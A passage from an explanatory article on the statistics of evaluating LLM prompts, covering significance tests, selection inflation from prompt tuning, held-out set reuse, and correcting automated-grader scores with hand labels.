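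| Method | Difference needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging help much more together than separately. The builder could run each prompt five times on every email and record how often each email passes. An email that goes from passing one run in five to passing all five is much better evidence of a fix than one that went from fail to pass when each prompt was run once. Averaging can't make up for having too few emails, though. Wang found that at a low temperature, the choice of questions could be a larger source of noise than the variation between runs.

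Repeated runs also show how consistent a prompt is. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

The 42% figure is correct if every attempt has the same 75% chance of passing. A prompt that always gets three quarters of the emails right and always fails on the rest also has a 75% pass rate, but 75% of the emails will pass all three times. Real systems fall between these two cases. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run and 15.5% in all five runs. If the agent had had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 0.5% of them in all five runs, so it must have been nearly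 certain to solve some tasks. The shop normally processes each email once, so the ordinary pass rate matters more to it than the share of emails that pass every time.

### A drop of two examples

Some published comparisons of prompts are as small as the shop's. In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, the January version of the paper on general-purpose rules, Commey (2026) replaced task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" template. With Llama 3 8B, the pass rate fell from 100% to 90% for extracting data and from 93.3% to 80% for answering from supplied documents, but rose from 53.3% to 66.7% for following instructions.

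The percentages look less dramatic as counts:

| Task | Examples | Task-specific prompt | Generic prompt | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 20 | 20 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Answering from documents | 15 | 14 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Following instructions | 15 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |

Each change is a net difference of two examples. For extraction, the original prompt had no failures to fix, so the change must be two losses and no gains, which gives p = 0.5. For the other tasks, p would be higher than 0.5 if some examples had moved in the opposite direction. Combining only the two declines gives p = 0.125 at the lowest, with four losses and no gains, but it would be unfair to leave out the task that improved. Over all 50 examples, the score went from 42 to 40.

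These results therefore can't show that the generic template is worse for extraction or document questions in general. They can still support the weaker claim that a helpful-sounding prompt change may break something that used to work, because one example that keeps failing on reruns is enough to show that. Commey also tested parts of the template separately and blamed generic rules that conflicted with the task. This may explain those failures, but with so few changed examples, it is weak evidence about prompts in general. Commey's rough guideline is that detecting a five-point difference takes 400 to 600 cases, which fits the 463 from the formula.

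The later version of the paper, which used 30 cases per task, reversed the result for extraction. The full improved prompt raised Llama 3's score from 0 to 28. The scoring now required the entire response to be valid JSON, a format other programs can read, but with the minimal prompt the model often added other text. This is the kind of large early effect Anthropic has in mind, and far fewer than 30 cases would have revealed it. On document questions, the same model's score fell from 19 to 16, a difference with a p-value of at least 0.25.

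The drop from 26 to 9 in the other model, Qwen 2.5, is much stronger evidence. Only four of the 30 cases had failed originally, so at most four can have improved while 21 got worse, and even that split gives p below 0.001. The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because half of the cases are variants generated from templates, so they are not fully independent. But chance could easily explain a net loss of two cases, and a loss of 17 is far too large for that.

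## Tuning a prompt on the examples that score it

Most builders revise a prompt more than once. Suppose the shop's builder writes ten versions of the refund prompt, runs them all on the same 20 emails and keeps the one that gets the most right. Suppose the versions are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the highest of the ten scores will average about 18.5 out of 20, or 92.6%, but the chosen prompt will still get only about 80% of next month's emails right. The difference of 12.6 points is selection inflation, the amount by which a chosen prompt's score on the tuning set exceeds its true pass rate.

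### Why the best of ten looks so good

A prompt with a true pass rate of 80% gets 18 or fewer of 20 emails right 93% of the time. The chance that all ten prompts do so is 0.931^10, or 49%, so the best count is 19 or 20 slightly more than half the time. In general, if F(k) is the chance that one prompt gets k or fewer emails right, the best of K equally good prompts has an expected count of:

n − [F(0)^K + F(1)^K + … + F(n − 1)^K]

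For ten prompts and 20 emails, the part in brackets adds up to 1.48, which leaves 18.52. The same calculation gives the inflation, in percentage points, for other cases:

| Prompts tried | 20 emails | 100 emails | 400 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 15 | 7 | 4 |

Most of the inflation in the score comes from the first few prompts tried. Even someone who revises a prompt once and reports the higher of the two scores can expect some inflation.

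Real prompts are rarely all equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard result to estimate how much. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true pass rates, and e the standard deviation of the luck in each score. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The best of K prompts will be about κ of these standard deviations above the average score, where κ is 1.03 for four prompts and 1.54 for ten. On average, luck accounts for a share e²/(s² + e²) of that lead. Multiplying the lead by this share gives:

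selection inflation ≈ κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

With 20 emails and pass rates around 80%, e is about 9 points. If s is 5 points, the best of ten prompts will look about 16 points better than the average one, but only about four of those points will be real. (The formula assumes bell curves and ignores the ceiling at 100%, so it runs slightly high. For ten equal prompts it gives 13.8 points instead of 12.6.)

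Only luck that differs between prompts counts towards e. If the 20 emails happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt win. Ten prompts that fail on the same emails will always tie, and their shared score will average 80%.

Versions of one prompt usually make many of the same mistakes. Suppose every version gets the same 70% of emails right and the same 10% wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the remaining 20% right. Each version's true pass rate is still 80%, but the best of ten scores 87% on average, so the inflation is seven points instead of 13.

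### Reporting too high a score and choosing a worse prompt

A builder who picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will report too high a score, but the chosen prompt will work as well as any of the others. If the prompts differ in quality, the builder may also pick the wrong one. Suppose one has a true pass rate of 90% and the other nine have 80%, again with unrelated mistakes. With 20 emails and ties broken at random, the builder picks the best prompt only 39% of the time. Otherwise, the builder deploys a prompt that is ten percentage points worse than one they already tested. With 100 emails, the builder would pick the best prompt roughly 85% of the time.

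Inflated scores on the tuning examples need not lead to a bad choice of prompt. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a language model its earlier prompts and their scores, and had it write new ones. They found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" this way. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the tuning examples than on the test examples. They argued that this matters less if every prompt's score is inflated by a similar amount, because the best prompt then still scores highest. In the two cases they checked, accuracy on a separate set of examples rose and fell with accuracy on the tuning examples.

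That argument fails when a small set can't separate prompts that really differ. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gives an example from August 2026. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, each with its own prompt, debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and an optimiser (a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the better ones) revised the three prompts. Two of the revised versions tied on the 24 development examples, but not on 120 held-out ones:

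| Version | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 (62.5%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| Revised, starting with the skeptic's prompt | 16 (66.7%) | 71 (59.2%) |
| Revised, starting with the expert's prompt | 16 (66.7%) | 61 (50.8%) |

Someone who broke the tie with a coin toss would have had an even chance of choosing a version that did worse than the original. The stronger version got every held-out example right that the weaker one did, and ten more. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.002 for this difference, though Ji also had other versions to compare. Nobody had tuned the original on the 24 examples, but it also scored nine points lower on the held-out ones. The 24 were probably easier, so most of the drop in the revised versions' scores may not come from selection.

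In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (November 2026) looked for the same kind of bad choice and found almost none. They examined 12 optimiser runs on a task of spotting toxic comments in six languages, and checked whether each run had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. The best prompt in a run appeared to beat the returned one by an average of 2.1 points of accuracy in each prompt's worst language. But this figure is itself a case of selection inflation, because they had picked the best prompt on the same examples that scored it. When they picked the best prompt on half of the examples and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the returned prompt was 0.1 points ahead. The margin of error rules out an average loss of more than 1.1 points.

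The prompts within a run were practically equivalent, so the optimiser's choice among them made little difference. The result covers only one benchmark and one model, and the researchers could not have detected a loss of several points in an individual run. In Ji's case, the two tied versions did differ, but 24 examples were too few to show it.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang's October 2026 study measured both problems in far more runs. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the customer message." In each of 20 rounds, a language model received the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, then wrote four new versions. A program scored these on the tuning set and followed a greedy rule, keeping the best version if it beat the current instruction. Every round used the same tuning set, so a run could try 80 versions on the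 same examples. The researchers then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out examples.

The main runs used small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Usually the same model wrote the instructions and did the task. There were three tasks:

- sorting questions into 50 types according to the kind of answer they ask for (TREC)
- sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), which is the closest to the shop's task
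- solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K)

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each combination eight times. The averages for the greedy rule, in points, were:

| Task and model | Inflation, 16 examples | Inflation, 256 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
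| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tuning examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The difference was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

The bank messages are the most worrying case for the shop. With 16 examples, scores on the tuning set rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the held-out examples fell slightly. Four of the eight runs ended with a worse instruction than they started with.

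A larger tuning set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the maths problems. No method gained more than about three points on those problems, so even perfect measurement would have revealed little improvement.

Inflation grew as the runs went on, partly because most later rewrites did harm. With 16 examples, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the second half of the run, after subtracting the starting instruction's error on that set. In separate runs, the researchers scored every version on 600 held-out examples. The first rewrite of a bare sentence often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. When most rewrites are harmful and the tuning set is small, some harmful ones will look like improvements. On the bank messages,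 five of the 12 changes that the greedy rule accepted with 16 examples made the instruction worse.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried three ways of requiring more evidence before accepting a change, but none beat the greedy rule over whole runs. The first was a one-sided McNemar test at the 0.05 level. The second was to choose a version on one half of the tuning set and confirm it on the other. The third was a rule that took account of how often changes had helped in earlier runs.

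With 16 examples and the smaller model on TREC, the McNemar test accepted two changes in eight runs, while the greedy rule accepted 22. Both changes accepted by the test were real improvements, and four of those accepted by the greedy rule were harmful. The greedy runs still gained 7.4 points more, because the test rejected most of the good changes along with the bad ones. The other two rules ended about two points below the greedy rule on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

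Stricter rules did help when the researchers judged single decisions on fresh examples. Over a whole run, though, the greedy rule may become stricter by itself, because an instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score that later versions have to beat on the same examples. The researchers call this lock-in, but their data don't prove that it explains the result. The same thing could happen at the shop, where the revised prompt already has 19 out of 20, so even a much better prompt could beat it by only one email.

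These results don't mean that a builder should always accept the higher score. The greedy rule did well on TREC because the starting sentence was so poor that it could be improved a lot. On the bank messages, the McNemar test with 16 examples accepted no changes, and its result was about as good as any other.

### A newer model and two optimisers

Hu and Tang also tried a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction instead of a bare sentence. They then tested two prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, starting from the bare sentence. GEPA examines failures and keeps adding new versions to a pool. MIPROv2 draws up a list of instructions at the start and searches among them. With both optimisers, Qwen3.5-4B did the task and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions.

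This table compares the gain on the tuning examples ("apparent") with the gain on the 600 held-out ones ("real"), in points:

| Method and task | Apparent, 16 examples | Real, 16 examples | Apparent, 256 examples | Real, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewriting, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Own rewriting, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
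| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC, GEPA produced equally good prompts with 16 and 256 examples, although the apparent gain with 16 was more than twice the real one. The comparison held the total number of scored outputs fixed, so the smaller set left room for a pool of 91 versions instead of nine. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. (GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures don't contradict their published gains.)

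MIPROv2 had the same list of instructions with either set, so it could not compensate with extra search in the same way. On TREC, its real gain with 16 examples was half as large. Three of its ten runs with 16 examples returned the original prompt, because six to nine versions tied for the best score and the program kept the first. Ji's two versions tied for the same reason.

### How far this applies to editing by hand

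No person edited a prompt in any of these runs, but the builder follows a similar routine. The builder also reads a few failures, rewrites the prompt and keeps the new version if the count goes up on the same emails.

Someone working by hand might try five versions instead of 80, which limits how much the score is inflated. They can also read the outputs and reject a version that scored best by luck. A person would probably propose fewer harmful changes than a small model does, although replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote the prompts with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the share of harmful rewrites.

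On the other hand, the builder writes each change with particular tuning emails in mind. In Hu and Tang's main runs, the mistakes given to the model came from a separate pool, so it could not tailor an instruction to the tuning examples. In their earlier exploratory runs, the mistakes came from the tuning set itself, and late inflation with 16 examples was 16.5 points, compared with 13.6 in the main runs. That difference is within the margin of error, and the two sets of runs covered different mixes of models and tasks.

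Tailoring can inflate a score even if the builder revises the prompt only once. If the sentences about old orders and general questions worked only for the emails that prompted them, the rise from 17 to 19 would not reflect any improvement on other emails. That seems unlikely, because both sentences state general rules. A rule that an email containing "send it back, Jo" is a refund request would be much more suspicious. Before keeping an edit, the builder can ask whether it would help a customer who isn't in the spreadsheet.

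### How repeated looks wear out a held-out set

Suppose the builder puts 20 emails aside as a held-out set, but scores each new version on them and stops editing once one gets at least 19 right. If every version has a true pass rate of 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of reaching 19 grows with each look:

| Versions scored on the held-out set | Chance that at least one gets 19 or 20 |
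|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 76% |

After ten looks at the held-out set, the builder is more likely than not to have a prompt that scores at least 95% on it but is only 80% accurate. This happens even if the builder never reads the emails, because using the scores to decide when to stop editing turns the held-out set into a second tuning set. Scoring a prompt again after the last decision does no harm, since no choice depends on the result.

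The problem is old in statistics. Dwork and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout* (2015), studied how to limit the overfitting that comes from reusing held-out data. Reuse inflates scores more slowly on large sets, as the table of inflation shows, which helps to explain why ImageNet's rankings held up after so much reuse.

Researchers run into this problem when they compare several prompts on one test set. In Ji's study, the best of seven revised prompts beat the original by 5.8 points on the 120 held-out examples. The p-value was 0.016 before correcting for the seven comparisons and about 0.11 after. The gain was 5.0 points on a second set of 120 examples, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

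Marchenko and Somov suggest comparing the best gain with what chance alone would give. They repeatedly resample the test examples, subtract each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt is better than the original on average, and record the largest remaining gain each time. On one set of comments, the best of 36 prompts improved accuracy for its worst group by 1.9 points. The best of 36 would have gained 2.7 points on average by chance alone, so the 1.9-point gain is no evidence of improvement.

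*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a way to correct the reported score. The researchers tuned prompts for eleven models on maths and law questions, then scored all the shortlisted prompts on questions that the tuning had not used. The highest of these scores was, on average, one to three points above their reference value. In one group of 44 maths comparisons, using the highest score led to the same conclusion as the reference value only 21 times on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

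Their method, SIREN, splits the new questions in two. It uses scores on one part to weight the shortlisted prompts, and the other part to measure how well the weighted mix performs. Averaged over ten splits, SIREN's figures were within about 0.2 points of the reference, and its verdicts matched the reference in 42 of the same 44 cases.

The comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. A shop would use the best prompt, which may really be better than average, so the one-to-three-point gap mixes error with a real difference, as the researchers acknowledge. It is simpler for a builder launching one prompt to choose it first and then score it on emails that weren't used to choose it.

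### What the remedies cost

The cleanest remedy is to score only the final prompt on a held-out set, such as 50 newly labelled emails. Selecting the prompt does not inflate this score, though the score still has the usual margin of error.

The labels take time and can't guide any edits. If the score is disappointing and the builder goes back to editing, those 50 emails join the tuning set, and the next final score needs new ones. This is a small price at a shop that gets new mail every day, but a much larger one where labelling takes experts months. (The prompt for an automated grader needs the same separation.)

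Using fresh examples for every decision keeps an early lucky score from distorting later comparisons, but ten decisions on 20 emails each would take 200 labels instead of 20. Picking the best of several versions on fresh emails also still inflates the winner's score, so the builder needs a final check. Hu and Tang tried fresh examples in one setting, with 64 examples a round and three runs. The process accepted 33 changes and ended with a real gain of 14.4 points, compared with 16 changes and 21.3 points when they reused the same examples. They suggest that more harmful changes were accepted because new versions no longer had to beat a lucky score. Three runs are too few to settle this, but fresh examples clearly don't guarantee an improvement.

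Trying fewer prompts requires no extra labels. Cutting the number from ten to two reduces the inflation on 20 emails from 13 points to five, but the builder may never write the prompt that would have been best. A compromise is to test many prompts on a few examples, then repeatedly drop the worst half and test the rest on more examples. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. Eight prompts could start on ten emails, the best four continue to 20 and the best two to 40. That takes 160 outputs instead of the 320 needed to run all eight on 40 emails. A good prompt can still drop out early through bad luck, so the researchers repeat the process with different starting numbers of prompts and examples. The winner's score can still be inflated, because it comes from the examples used to select it.

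The last remedy is to score only the first and final prompts on examples that the builder never used for selection. Hu and Tang tested how well this measures the real gain, using 151 runs with 16 tuning examples and an average real gain of 6.2 points:

| Unused examples | Extra outputs to score | Typical error in the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (gain on the tuning set) | 0 | 15.5 points |
| 16 | 32 | 10.7 points |
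| 32 | 64 | 7.7 points |
| 64 | 128 | 5.7 points |
| 128 | 256 | 4.4 points |

Running the check on 64 unused examples increased the number of outputs scored by a tenth and removed the average bias, but the remaining error was still nearly as large as the average gain. Detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred examples, as in any comparison of two prompts.

Scoring the first prompt on the new examples as well shows whether they are harder. Ji's original version also dropped, from 62.5% to 53.3%. Without that result, readers might have blamed tuning for the whole fall in the revised versions' scores. The shop's builder could label 64 new emails in an hour or two, run both prompts on them and report both counts.

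All these checks use the same model as the tuning, so they can't show whether an improvement depends on that model. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had produced significant gains for the initially worst group on Gemma 3 12B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. When the shop replaces a retired model, the builder should rescore the first prompt along with the tuned one, because the first may do better on the new model.

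## Checking an automated grader against a few hand labels

Labelling several hundred outputs by hand for every new prompt is slow, so many builders have a language model do the grading. Suppose the shop has 5,000 old emails, and nobody has written the right answers for them. A short program would have nothing to compare the outputs with, but an automated grader can read each email with its output and return pass or fail. The builder then labels a small sample of the same outputs by hand and compares those labels with the grader's verdicts to decide how far to trust the rest.

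### Two rates instead of one

Two numbers describe how well a grader matches the hand labels:

- a is the share of good outputs that the grader passes
- b is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails

Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity, but which rate gets which name depends on what counts as a positive. The hamel.dev guide counts an error as a positive, so its "true positive rate" is b.

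People often report plain agreement instead, which misleads when most outputs are good. Suppose the builder labels 200 of the revised prompt's outputs and finds 190 good and 10 bad:

| | Grader that passes everything | Grader with a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 190 of 190 | 171 of 190 |
| Bad outputs failed | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreement with hand labels | 95% | 89.5% |

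The first grader is useless, but it matches the builder's labels more often than the second. Cohen's kappa would show the problem, since it is 0 for the first grader and 0.39 for the second, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. The second grader fails 27 outputs, of which only eight are bad. That may be acceptable if a clerk rereads everything the grader fails, but the grader's raw pass rate would be far too low.

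### Correcting the pass rate

If the true pass rate is p, the grader passes a share a of the good outputs and wrongly passes a share 1 − b of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 80% of the first prompt's 5,000 outputs, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8. The corrected rate is 0.60/0.70, or 86%.

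*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the raw score can err in either direction. With these values of a and b, it is too high when the true pass rate is below 67% and too low when it is above. Differences between prompts also shrink to a + b − 1 times their true size, so a ten-point improvement would look like seven points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to real data. It used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or not. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. Even at these good rates, the correction can matter a lot when similar pairs are rare. If the model had called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, because most of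 the 5% would be false positives.

### When b rests on ten bad outputs

The builder has to estimate a and b from the hand labels. Suppose the builder labels 70 outputs chosen at random from the 5,000 and finds 60 good and 10 bad. The grader passes 54 of the 60 good outputs and fails 8 of the 10 bad ones, so the estimates are 0.9 for a and 0.8 for b.

The Wilson interval for 8 out of 10 is 49% to 94%. If b were 0.49, the corrected pass rate would be 74%, and if b were 0.94, it would be 88%. The uncertainty in a matters even more here, although a was estimated from six times as many outputs. The interval for 54 out of 60 is 80% to 95%. With b fixed at 0.8, the corrected rate would be 100% at the low end of that interval and 80% at the high end. Most outputs are good, so a small error in a affects most of the verdicts.

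Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both rates and the number of graded outputs. For the shop, it runs from 74% to 98%. The builder already has hand labels for 70 random outputs, 60 of them good, and the ordinary Wilson interval for 60 out of 70 is 76% to 92%. Lee and colleagues' interval is wider, so using their formula to add 5,000 machine verdicts makes the estimate less certain.

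The formula divides by a + b − 1, known as Youden's J, so it becomes unstable when J is near zero. For the grader that passes everything, J is exactly zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected score.

Fiedler also warns against measuring a and b on one model's outputs and reusing them for another's. In one test, Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions with a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, so it could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. The problem is probably milder for the shop, because its two prompts run on the same model. But if the revised prompt makes the model explain its answers, the explanations may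 lead the grader to accept more wrong ones, so the builder should label some outputs from each prompt.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians introduced another way to combine the two kinds of label in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It doesn't need a and b. For an average such as a pass rate, the formula is:

estimate = grader's rate on all outputs + (hand rate − grader's rate on the hand-labelled outputs)

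The part in brackets measures the grader's bias. On the 70 labelled outputs, the builder passes 86% and the grader 80%, so the grader is about six points too harsh. If it passed 84% of all 5,000 outputs, the estimate would be six points higher, at 90%. The same formula works for marks out of ten. The estimate is right on average, however poor the grader, as long as the hand-labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs.

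A poor grader does add noise, so a later version, PPI++, gives its verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = hand rate + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the hand-labelled outputs)

With λ = 0, only the hand labels count, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. With many graded outputs, the best λ is the covariance between the hand labels and the grader's verdicts, divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts. For the shop, this is 0.54, so the estimate would be 88% instead of 90%.

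The saving depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts move together. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and machine scores. (They compare pairs of translation systems, so their scores are differences between two systems.) For pass-or-fail verdicts, the squared correlation works out to:

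(a + b − 1)² × p(1 − p) / [observed × (1 − observed)]

For the shop, this is 0.375, so the 70 hand labels combined with the grader give an estimate as precise as about 112 hand labels alone. When 95% of outputs are good, the same grader reduces the number of hand labels needed by only 20%.

These are the standard errors of each method, in percentage points, for a grader with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 and 5,000 graded outputs:

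| Method | 86% good, 70 hand labels | 95% good, 200 hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Correction with a and b | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The order of the last three rows is expected. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction with a and b. For pass-or-fail labels, they also proved that no method can do better than the version with the best λ without further assumptions.

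### Small samples weaken the guarantee

In practice, the builder has to estimate λ from the same few hand labels. The PPI++ paper says the method always improves on the hand labels alone, but its proof concerns large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that in small samples, if the scores follow a bell curve, the method helps only when the correlation between human and machine scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of hand labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100, which a decent grader should exceed.

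The intervals are a bigger problem because the usual calculation treats λ as known, so it always gives a narrower interval than the hand labels alone, even when the real error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with good machine predictions (a correlation of 0.81). With 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. To correct this, they estimate λ on half of the labels, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This brought coverage back to about that of the hand labels alone, but the method needs a higher correlation to help (0.35 with 20 labels).

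Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used the method to test which of two systems is better. In their simulations, the standard test gave too many false positives when there were few hand labels. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap would arise by chance, was more reliable.

On real translations, 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Combining those scores with 20 to 200 human labels raised that rate to close to 95%.

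*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many hand labels to collect. They reduce to the ordinary formulas when the machine labels carry no information, so a cautious builder can plan as if there were no grader.

### Labels for building a grader

Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. They want a separate grader for each type, because asking one grader to catch many kinds of mistake is the most common reason it disagrees with people. The labels go into three sets:

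| Set | Share of labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | Examples that may appear in the grader's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | Finding disagreements and improving the prompt |
| Test | 40–45% | One final measurement of both rates |

A grader's prompt needs an untouched test set for the same reason the refund prompt does. The training set can be small because a prompt only has room for a few examples, but the other two sets need to be larger because they are used to measure rates.

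Husain and Shankar would like 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the development and test sets. Even 30 of each requires 120 labels, or at least 133 with the training examples, so a builder who stops at 100 will have too few. More labels narrow the interval for b, which is 63% to 90% if the grader catches 24 of 30 bad outputs and 67% to 89% if it catches 40 of 50. These intervals are narrow enough to reject a poor grader but too wide to tell a good one from a very good one.

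Finding the failures may take longer than labelling them. If 5% of outputs are bad, the builder would have to read about 1,200 random outputs to find 60 failures, and far more to find 60 of one rare type. If the builder collected only failures that the grader had flagged, b, the share of failures the grader catches, would be 100% by construction. Customer complaints or a keyword search are safer sources, though they may favour obvious mistakes.

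Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, so it can't use a test set that is half failures. Lee and colleagues show that the correction with a and b still works, provided the grader is as accurate on good outputs, and on bad ones, in the test set as in ordinary use. An even split doesn't give the most precise pass rate, though. With the shop's numbers, Lee and colleagues' rule would put about 74 of every 100 labels on good outputs, because a matters more to the estimate.

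Building and checking an automated grader is a lot of work for one failure type, and the grader needs regular maintenance afterwards. Husain and Shankar would build one only for failures that persist after the obvious fixes to the prompt and that code can't check.

### Researchers who label texts with models

Social scientists face the same problem with higher stakes, because their labels become evidence for published claims. They have long paid students or experts to mark, say, whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Many now use a language model for this.

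*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes a procedure close to Husain and Shankar's. Researchers first have people label a balanced subset of the texts and keep it out of the prompt. They then decide how closely the model must agree with those labels, a target that should suit both the research question and the difficulty of the task. In the guide's example, which rates how specific students' study goals are, agreement among four expert annotators exceeded 0.85, so it is fair to expect a similar figure from a model. Only after setting the target do researchers look for a prompt, in three steps (explore, select, evaluate) designed to limit overfitting.

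Fang and colleagues warn that even very accurate labels can bias later analysis. Suppose half the texts in each of two groups express some opinion. A model produces no false positives, but it detects the opinion 95% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second, perhaps because the second group uses more slang. Its labels are 95% accurate overall, but they put the share of texts expressing the opinion at 47.5% in one group and 42.5% in the other. With 2,000 texts in each group, this difference would be statistically significant on a standard test. The guide therefore advises researchers who plan to compare groups to include enough human labels from each.

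### How often the conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science, with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, first with the human labels and again with each model's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

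The error rate averaged 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. It weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, so a researcher who always concluded "no difference" would also have a 50% error rate. By task, the rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. Missed differences were more common than false ones, as one would expect from the shrinking factor a + b − 1.

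The researchers use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intends them. Someone seeking a particular result could pick among the tested models and prompts to produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and to reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. Yet prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in error rates, so no style of prompt is reliably safer, even though some combination of model and prompt will usually give the desired answer on a particular hypothesis.

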